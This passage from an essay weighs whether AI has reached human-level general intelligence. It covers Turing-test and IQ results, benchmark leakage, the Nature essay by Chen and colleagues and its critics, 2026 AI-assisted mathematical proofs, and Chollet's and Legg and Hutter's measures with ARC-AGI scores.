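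GPT-4.5 depended heavily on the persona. When it had none, interrogators picked the real person 64% of the time, even though the model had been told it was taking the test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are worse at working out how to do so. The human witnesses had no persona, and Jones and Bergen accept that people might have done equally well with one. They also reply that a model cannot pass with superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This is a good reply to the charge that the models only fooled careless judges, but it does not make the test a measure of intelligence.

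Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something any AI should know. Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

Even for this one task, the 73% win rate does not determine *q*. If all the human witnesses were equally convincing, GPT-4.5 would have had a 73% chance against each of them, so it would have been better than all of them and *q* would be 1. At the other extreme, it could have won every game against 46% of the witnesses and half of its games against the rest. That also gives 73% overall, but GPT-4.5 would have been better than only 46% of them. The win rate alone does not prove that GPT-4.5 beat most people at seeming human for five minutes, though it probably did.

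### Why IQ scores mislead

Instead of testing one kind of task after another, we could give AI an intelligence test. By 2025, people were doing this with chatbots and reporting scores of 100 or more, where 100 is the human average. These scores don't by themselves show that AI is more intelligent than half of humanity, because a far simpler program had scored above 100 on some IQ tests long before. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described this program, which grew out of an undergraduate project and had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It could do nothing except answer a few common types of question, such as finding the missing number in a series or an ending that completes several words. On other types, it got the score expected from random guessing.

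An IQ test is informative about people because those who do well on its tasks tend to do well on other tasks too. Pothos and Widdows (2025) note in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that such tests predict how well people do at school and at work. The 960-line program could solve number series because it contained a procedure for them, so its success was not evidence of other abilities. Similarly, a language model may do well on a vocabulary test because it has seen every word many times in training, so its large vocabulary need not be a sign of other strengths, as it is in a person.

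Riemer and Peter make the same argument about the bar exam. A student who passes will probably make a competent lawyer, but a model that passes may be unable to advise a nervous client. They are right that we cannot assume a model that passes can do the rest of the job, but the majority argument does not need that assumption. If answering legal questions in writing is one of the tasks on the list, a model that answers them well has done that task, even if it cannot do the rest of a lawyer's job.

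Defenders of AI's scores can also reply that the objection weakens as the range of tasks widens. A short program can handle a few types of puzzle, but nobody has written one that can also pass a law exam, comfort someone and forecast elections. Language models that are better at one task also tend, to some extent, to be better at others. Across ten models, One Useful Thing found a correlation of 0.89 between MMLU scores and ratings from users who asked their own questions and compared the models' answers. Romero and colleagues add that AI and people both tend to make more mistakes on harder questions, as long as researchers measure difficulty well.

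These correlations support less than they seem to. The first shows that models better at one task are usually better at another, but not how any of them compare with people. A new model could improve at both recalling facts and following long conversations, and still be better than most people at recall but worse at following conversations. The reply is strongest when it relies on direct tests instead of correlations, because testing more kinds of task leaves fewer to guess about.

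### Leaked questions, easy questions and false confidence

Testing a task directly only works if the questions are new to the model. If its training data included an exam's questions and answers, a high score may only show that it remembers them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind framework, describes existing benchmarks as insufficient, partly because many of the good ones are fully public, and recommends private questions.

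Developers can also raise a score by training a model on similar questions, which Riemer and Peter compare to cramming. This is less of a problem for the majority argument, because people also practise on past papers, and the skill they gain is real if it works on new questions of the same type. But after cramming, an exam score is a poor guide to performance on other types of task.

Leaked questions and cramming make AI look better than it is at tasks on the test. Leaving out easy questions can hide tasks at which it is worse than most people. Test makers have little reason to include questions that almost everyone gets right, because those questions don't separate strong candidates from weak ones. But a few mistakes on such questions can put an AI behind nearly everybody. Suppose a test has 40 easy questions and each adult has a 99% chance of getting each one right. An AI that answers 38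 correctly scores 95%, yet about 94% of adults would do better.

Language models have a history of making mistakes on tasks that people find easy. GPT-4 could diagnose a patient well and then get the simple arithmetic for a prescription wrong, and chatbots in 2024 were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Many of these examples no longer apply to newer models, but Burnell and colleagues still recommend including tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Following a long conversation would be one such task, because almost every adult can do it and AI has trouble with it. Burnell and colleagues also warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task.

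Exam scores also don't show how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. Many exams score a wrong answer no lower than a blank, which rewards guessing. In everyday use, a confident false answer can do more harm than admitting ignorance. Forecasting scores penalise false confidence. Giving a 95% chance to something that does not happen adds a penalty of 0.90, while giving it a 60% chance adds only 0.36. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test with 300 prediction-market questions, in which leading models were consistently overconfident. Most did worse than if they had always given the base rate, which is how often such events happen. The best forecasting systems of 2026 must have reduced this problem, since they could not match superforecasters otherwise. But their results don't show how often a chatbot invents an answer to an ordinary question, or whether most people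 would do so less often.

### The study that is missing

Apart from a few exceptions such as ARC-AGI, hard benchmarks mostly compare AI with experts or include no human comparison. *TasteVal* (2026), a recent test of judgement in AI research, compares AI with 24 people who have relevant research experience and uses the best human attempt at each task as the score to beat. Such comparisons can support the majority argument, since an AI that beats experts has very likely beaten ordinary adults too. They cannot do much to refute it, because an AI that loses to experts may still be ahead of everyone else.

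When researchers do include non-experts, they often use whoever is easiest to recruit, such as students or online workers. Romero and colleagues tried to get around this by having language models use a smaller group's results to estimate how a whole population would do on a question. When they checked the method on populations whose results they already had, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 points on school mathematics and science. The method may help fill gaps, but it cannot yet replace testing people.

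A more basic problem is that nobody has drawn a random sample of written tasks. Researchers choose tasks because they are difficult, easy to mark or commercially important, so we cannot infer the share of all written tasks on which AI beats people from the share of benchmarks on which it does.

Researchers could run a better study by asking a representative group of adults to record everything they read, write or work out on paper for two weeks, then drawing tasks at random from these records. This sample would weight tasks by how often people do them, so anyone who wanted to weight all tasks equally would need a different sample.

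The study would also need a representative group of people to compare with the AI. Burnell and colleagues propose adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Romero and colleagues want scales based on the whole world's population, which would be a lower bar. The researchers would have to give people and AI the same instructions and tools, pay people more for better answers, and hide from the judges whether a person or the AI wrote each answer. They would also have to keep the tasks private, run the AI several times on each one, and let an independent group check the results.

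The sample of tasks need not be huge. If AI beat most people at 60% of the sampled tasks, a sample of 100 would be just enough to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that it leads at more than half of all written tasks. If it beat them at 55%, the sample would need about 400 tasks.

The premise that AI beats most people at most written tasks is probably true, but it will remain unproven until someone runs such a study. The best systems of 2026 almost certainly beat most adults at forecasting and at exams in subjects that most adults have never studied. The evidence on short texts, advice and persuasion also favors AI, but most of it comes from older models, and much of it compares them with experts or depends on readers' tastes. The premise could still be false if AI does worse than most people at the ordinary reading and writing that nearly everyone can do, and if that makes up a large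 enough share of written tasks.

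## The argument that human-level behaviour is enough

Nobody has done the count of tasks that the majority argument depends on. The strongest academic case that AGI has arrived doesn't need one. In the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which uses the example of Stephen Hawking, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that we should judge AI's intelligence as we judge other people's. We judge a colleague's intelligence by what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their head, and the four researchers think we now have at least as much evidence of this kind for language models.

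### Steps of the argument

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and then use a looser one that requires sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains, more than superficially. They accept that no exact line separates sufficient from insufficient, and they rely on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it.

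The looser definition makes the conclusion easier to reach. A system could do well in all five domains and still be unable to do many things that people do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, notes a similar slip in the essay from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

Chen and colleagues next list four things that general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universal, since nobody can do every cognitive task. It also need not resemble human intelligence, because the human brain is only one way to build a mind, and it need not be superintelligence. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, thought this standard was too lenient. A model has far more data, memory and energy than any person, so the reader suggested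 comparing it with a human using the same energy and space. That comparison would measure the model's efficiency, but an inefficient intelligence can still be general.

In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson sets out three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two levels. They argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

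The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Probabilities can make this more precise. Let *I* be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence, *N* the hypothesis that it does not, and *B* the behaviour we have seen. Then

P(*I* | *B*) / P(*N* | *B*) = (P(*I*) / P(*N*)) × (P(*B* | *I*) / P(*B* | *N*))

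The left side is the odds that the system is intelligent, given the behaviour we have seen. The right side is the odds we started with, multiplied by how many times more likely the behaviour is if the system is intelligent than if it is not. Suppose a model passes an exam full of familiar questions. If an intelligent system would pass with probability 0.9, and an unintelligent one trained on similar questions with probability 0.6, the pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Now suppose the model solves a problem unlike anything in its training data. If an intelligent system would solve it with probability 0.5, and an unintelligent one with probability 0.01, the solution multiplies the odds by 50. These numbers are invented, but they show why so much of the dispute is about new problems. How a system came to exist also matters, because it affects the odds we start with.

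### What changed after 2023

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made an earlier version of this case in 2023, arguing that language models were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they attempted, the languages they used, the kinds of input they accepted, and their "instructability", the ability to pick up a new task from a description or a few examples. They thought instructability was especially important because it extends a model's range beyond the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though today's computers are far faster and more reliable.

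Their case was stronger on breadth than depth. They admitted that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. By February 2026, Chen and colleagues could point to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models had helped leading mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that experiments had confirmed. GPT-4.5 had also passed the Turing test.

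Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguished prescriptive from empirical criticisms. Prescriptive critics insist that a system work in a particular way, whatever tests it passes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject such criticisms because they think passing a good test should be enough, and that we should amend any test for which it isn't. Empirical critics predict that systems built in a certain way will fail, and the success of such a system can rebut that prediction.

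### Replies to ten objections

Chen and colleagues consider ten objections: that language models only parrot their training data, have no world models, understand only words, have no bodies, lack agency, lack a sense of self, learn inefficiently, hallucinate, produce too little economic benefit, and are too alien.

Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" say the models recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, and so must fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that the evidence against this view grows as the models succeed at more tasks. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* they add that the patterns in human language are rich enough "to encode much of the structure of reality itself".

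Several readers of Leiter Reports preferred a more technical version of the objection, that models can interpolate between the examples they have seen but cannot extrapolate beyond them. Another reader answered that this distinction is hard to apply to data with many dimensions, where almost every new case counts as extrapolation. For example, if one feature is measured in 1,000 examples, the chance that a new example falls within their range is 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. With 1,000 unrelated features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14%. The other 86% of new examples lie outside the range on at least one feature, so a model that handles them well is already extrapolating in this sense. The critics need to say what kind of extrapolation they mean, and their clearest example is original mathematics.

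A world model is an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues say that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. Written text already answers many ordinary what-if questions, so a good test of this ability needs unusual ones. The statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. According to an early 2026 comment on Leiter Reports, they drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. A reader who works in computer vision replied that developers had probably trained the image software separately and attached it to the language model afterwards. If so, the mistake is better evidence of how developers had connected the parts than of what the language model knew about possums. The reader expected models to pass the test within one to three years.

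The same discussion produced a good example to support the objection that models understand only words. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs the blog, said that law professors find that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. In his view, judges sometimes rely on policy or political preferences they never mention in their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions cannot learn about them. One reader replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The reply is fair, and a model could also learn from feedback on its decisions. But if much practical knowledge is unwritten, models will not know a lot that people know.

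Chen and colleagues add two examples to Hawking to argue that general intelligence doesn't require a capable body: a brain kept alive in a vat, and an entity that answers every question accurately but never moves. Will Conner objects, in the Daily Nous discussion, that we might call these intelligent without calling them generally intelligent. A Leiter Reports reader, who thought AI had already mastered some real aspects of human intelligence, worried that human learning also depends on older and messier bodily systems, and that a machine that learns only from prediction and reward may need them too. If this empirical criticism is right, AI should do badly at some tasks, perhaps at understanding emotions, and we can count those failures against it without separately requiring a body.

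The objection about agency is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues grant that models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They reply that the Oracle of Delphi would still count as intelligent if it answered accurately but only when asked. Conner thought this argument was far from sufficient, because a general intelligence plausibly must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. A Leiter Reports reader gave a possible reason for this requirement. Nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, and if a user has to decide what is worth doing, the generality belongs partly to the user.

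AI agents already do some of this deciding. In August 2026, Anthropic described how its model Claude had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude did not solve it at that point, but it found a new related result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. People chose the overall goal, and the model found something worth pursuing within it. Many employees work in a similar way and nobody doubts their general intelligence, although they can also set goals of their own. Another reader of Leiter Reports suggested that companies withhold this ability from their models for safety reasons, since a model with its own goals would be unpredictable. That would explain why the models lack the ability, but they would still not meet a threshold that requires independent goals.

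Chen and colleagues' replies to the other objections vary in strength. They say that hallucination is becoming rarer and that people also confidently assert false memories. But a Daily Nous reader noted that a human professor can usually say roughly where their answers are likely to be weak, while a model's mistakes are harder to predict. On inefficient learning, Chen and colleagues compare two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. They also point out that evolution gave children a head start. This reply works if intelligence is what a system can do now, but not if it is the ability to learn. They treat speed and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not parts of it, and they see no reason why an alien intelligence could not be general. A sense of self seems to bear more on consciousness than on ability.

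### Looking behind the behaviour

Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro joined Marcus in replying to the essay. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so behaviour alone cannot show that a system has the abilities that make up general intelligence. Their classic example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

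Their more recent evidence is a 2025 study by Quattrociocchi and other colleagues. People and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same final classifications, but they used different criteria. When a source was politically controversial and the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, citing uncertainty, a lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to classify sources confidently even when the material included explicit warnings of uncertainty. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus take this as a sign that the models rely on what sounds plausible instead of weighing evidence.

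This is a real weakness, but it does not show that behaviour is a poor guide to ability. The researchers found the difference through behaviour, by looking at confidence and reasons as well as final classifications. Similarly, further tests could show how little the pigeons understood. Chen and colleagues can also accept that the processes differ, since they do not require AI to resemble humans. The objection works best as a warning about narrow tests. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite medical models that stayed accurate when researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests that the models were not using it. The models also became unstable after small changes to the test. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more broadly that rising benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because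 existing benchmarks do not cover all of them. Even if this is true, it may be a reason to build better benchmarks.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an objection that no better benchmark could answer. In principle, a look-up table big enough to store a reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist in practice, because even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 possible exchanges of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the table shows that unintelligent systems can produce intelligent behaviour.

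The example proves that behaviour cannot guarantee intelligence, but an inference to the best explanation offers no guarantee anyway, and we know that language models are not look-up tables. Maudlin also argues that we should use everything we know about where the behaviour came from. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing fakes. In the formula, this means the odds should start lower for a computer than for a person. That seems right, but evidence can overcome low odds. If they start at 1 to 100, two independent results that each multiply them by 50 bring them to 25 to 1. When another reader asked whether any performance could be good enough on its own, Maudlin said no, which makes his objection prescriptive.

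Maudlin's argument relies on the origin of the behaviour, while *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*, relies on its mechanism. The concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, which is a natural phenomenon. We do not fully understand how the human mind works, and we have no rival to intelligence as an explanation for its behaviour. Engineers built language models, however, and Vannacci thinks that their known mechanism, the statistical prediction of text, explains what they do without reference to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

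This standard is too demanding. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, people would fail the standard too, yet they would be as intelligent as before. Explaining behaviour by a mechanism need not rule out explaining it by intelligence, since the mechanism may be how the system manages to be intelligent. Vannacci also overstates what is known. Engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it solves a given problem. Bergen, one of the essay's four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

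Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to using behavioural tests on systems designed to pass them. Turing proposed looking for signs of thought, but AI companies train models to produce those signs. Using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is therefore circular, and Salvaggio would say only that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law, for example. This objection is strong for tests that depend on impressions, such as seeming human in conversation or consoling a lonely person, but much weaker where the result can be checked. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, because code either runs or does not. The validity of a proof likewise does not depend on whether a machine wrote it.

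Critics can still say that the machine does not know what its words mean. John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, describes a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The person gives good answers without understanding them. Ali Hasan observed on Daily Nous that the essay's test for a world model conflicts with this argument and that the essay never addresses it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar view held by Goddu and colleagues, that models produce sophisticated language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth. The usual reply to Searle is that the whole system of person and rulebook might understand Chinese even if the person does not. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the common-sense threshold does not depend on the answer, because it is about how well a system performs,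 and the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would even if Searle is right.

### The parrot objection after the mathematics of 2026

When the *Nature* essay appeared, AI's record in research mathematics was modest. Models had solved some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that this mainly reflected fast searching and recombination of existing techniques, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports, by researchers who had used AI on these problems, supports them. The researchers thought the right expert could easily have solved any problem that the AI answered. One reader of the blog saw no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any.

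That prediction soon failed. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea about when certain polynomial functions can be reversed. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. AI also found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist, according to Quanta Magazine, so it was not only repeating its sources.

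In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

This sum is defined only for some values of *s*, but mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers in a standard way. The hypothesis states that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. It follows that the number of primes stays close to the expected pattern. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

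Alpöge contributed a good deal. He worked with Claude for about six weeks and guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

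Three days after that release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes this problem as a cousin of the question of whether P equals NP. On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The answer is no, because an internal Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't. People did less here than on the Riemann hypothesis. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) credits the work to the model and says that Anthropic's researchers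 confirmed it and improved the presentation.

These results refute the claim that language models must fail at truly new problems. The Riemann hypothesis is famous, and generations of experts had tried to prove it. Models may still work by recombining known techniques. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", so it is too early to say how many of its ideas are new. But human mathematicians also build on known techniques, and finding a combination that everyone had missed for 167 years is a discovery by any ordinary standard.

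One form of the parrot objection survives because it concerns the link between words and the world. In a well-known thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages that two people send each other. It can keep up small talk but cannot help when one of them describes an emergency involving things it has never encountered. Mathematics cannot test this objection, since a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. Advice about a family quarrel or a strange noise in a boiler depends much more on circumstances that nobody has written down. Models that learn from images and sound should be less like the octopus, but they still miss a lot of what people learn from daily life.

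The proofs also do not show that models are reliable. While working on its August result, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of itself to check its approaches, according to Scientific American. Mathematicians can discard failed attempts because they can reliably recognise a correct proof, but someone who asks for advice usually has no such check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that small changes to a task can cause models to make mistakes, and that the text they produce is sometimes inconsistent with their actions as agents.

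Almost nobody could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is evidence about whether AI can do something new, not about whether it does better than most people at most tasks. Before any of these results, AI already outperformed nearly all adults at advanced mathematics, with *q* close to 1. A threshold that required such discoveries would exclude nearly everyone, which is why Chen and colleagues class revolutionary breakthroughs as superhuman and do not rely on them.

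## The view that general intelligence is the ability to learn the unfamiliar

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a model can find something new in a field where its developers have trained it heavily. Some researchers think the real test of general intelligence is how a system handles tasks nobody has prepared it for. They don't accept a list of abilities as enough, however long, because the system may have acquired each one separately and be unable to do the next task.

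Chess is the standard example. In the 1970s many people thought that playing it well required the whole range of human reasoning. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, though the program was useless for anything except similar board games. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why skill at chess is evidence of broader ability in a person but not in Deep Blue. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that would also work on other problems. In Deep Blue's case, the engineers did the learning. Chollet concludes that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence, except the skill of learning many different things.

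Defining general intelligence as the ability to learn the unfamiliar gives sceptics an answer to the complaint that they change the test whenever a machine masters a task. Chollet thinks people who make this complaint credit a chess program, for example, with intelligence that belongs to its builders.

### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to turn this idea into mathematics. They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment could be a game, a maze or a market. The agent acts in it and gets back observations and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well things are going. Their formula is

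Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
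- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose chess takes 20 bits to describe and a simple guessing game takes 5 (real descriptions would be longer). A specialist that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 2^(−20), or about 0.000001. A beginner that earns a tenth of the reward in the guessing game scores about 0.003, more than 3,000 times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that can pick up simple patterns anywhere.

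The heavier weights for simple environments come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. As in the majority argument, the result depends on how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter do at least specify the weights, but they base them on program length, which has little to do with how much a task matters to people.

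Nobody can calculate the score of a person or a language model, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed a way to estimate the score, but acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. The formula also doesn't specify what score would count as human level.

Legg and Hutter's measure has another gap, which concerns learning. They write that the ability to deal with a hard problem immediately comes from experience, and that intelligence is the ability to adapt as fast as the problem allows. But on their measure, an agent whose designers had built in the answers for thousands of environments would score at least as well as one that had to work them out.

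### Counting what a skill cost

Chollet closes this gap by dividing by what the system started with. Leaving out some technical details, the measure is an average over many tasks of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far the task is from anything the system or its developers have encountered before. Recognising cats in new photographs is a small step from the training examples, while making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a bigger one. The denominator makes this a measure of learning. A Spanish speaker who picks up Portuguese in three months has not necessarily shown more talent for languages than a Korean speaker who takes a year.

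Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only within a limited range of tasks. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map, for example, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree within some range of tasks, so judging whether AI has reached AGI requires choosing a range and a level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

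Efficiency in learning may not be all we mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Children adapt quickly, but they make reasoning mistakes that adults know to avoid. If only efficiency counted, some children might be more intelligent than their parents. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to Chollet's definition but questions whether it captures the whole everyday notion. That doubt seems right, because efficient learning is strong evidence of intelligence, and so is having learned a great deal and using it well.

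Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, puts the view less mathematically. He says a general intelligence can start out not knowing how to do something and then figure it out. In *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, he points out that getting an AI to drive a car takes dozens of experts years of work, while a person needs a few hours of practice. An AGI would be a single design whose copies could teach themselves every job in the economy. The driving comparison is a little unfair because the learner has already spent years watching traffic and moving around, but hardly any of that experience was training for driving, and people also draw on it to learn to cook or keep accounts.

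### Accepting the evidence and rejecting the conclusion

Someone who holds this view can accept every claim in the majority argument about exams, forecasts and essays. Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at a known task by building in knowledge or by adding training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations with the right action for each, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the closest match. With enough data it could play any video game superbly, yet it would be no better at handling unfamiliar things than when it started.

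OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is an example of this. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Developers of language models also train them in particular skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how companies build training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job by themselves. That goes too far, because people who can learn on the job still benefit from school, and a company that trains a model once can give the skill to every copy. But because of this training, a model's skill with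 Excel is weak evidence of how it would manage with software that nobody had trained it to use.

A defender of the majority argument can reply that a skill gained through extensive training is still a skill. If a model finds the weak clause in a contract, the client has no reason to care how many contracts it was trained on. This reply works for the common-sense threshold, but people who think general intelligence means being able to learn need evidence from tasks that neither the model nor its developers have seen.

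### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to provide this evidence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, like objects and counting, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help.

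People find most of these tasks manageable. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited members of the public with no special training and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved, which is why it says humans can solve every task. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the average tester scored about 60%.

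That post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The author called this clear evidence that leading models were far below human-level general intelligence, and expected models to be only somewhat better two years later. By the end of the year, the best entry in ARC Prize's annual competition had reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per task. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, so the top AI score rose from far below the average tester's to far above it in about fifteen months.

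These impressive scores do not prove that models learn as people do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet's own argument supports this warning, because the format has been public since 2019 and developers can train models on as many similar puzzles as they like. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

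### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is harder to practice for because it replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Players know which actions are available, but not what the actions do or how to win. They have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. A person sees the game on a screen, while a model gets each frame as text.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco for *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Each person had one attempt at a game and received a flat fee, plus $5 for solving it. On each level, an AI model loses points if it takes more actions than the median for the testers who completed it, so completing a level by trying everything earns a low score. A model that takes fewer actions than the median gets up to 115% for the level, which can make up for a weaker score on another.

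A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves, because the median leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. ARC Prize published the results of 342 human attempts at 25 of the games, and players finished the game in only 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

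When the games came out in March 2026, no leading model scored even 1%, while many people had scored 100%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. The table shows later scores. Most of its 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the 70.3% is the figure Mowshowitz quotes.

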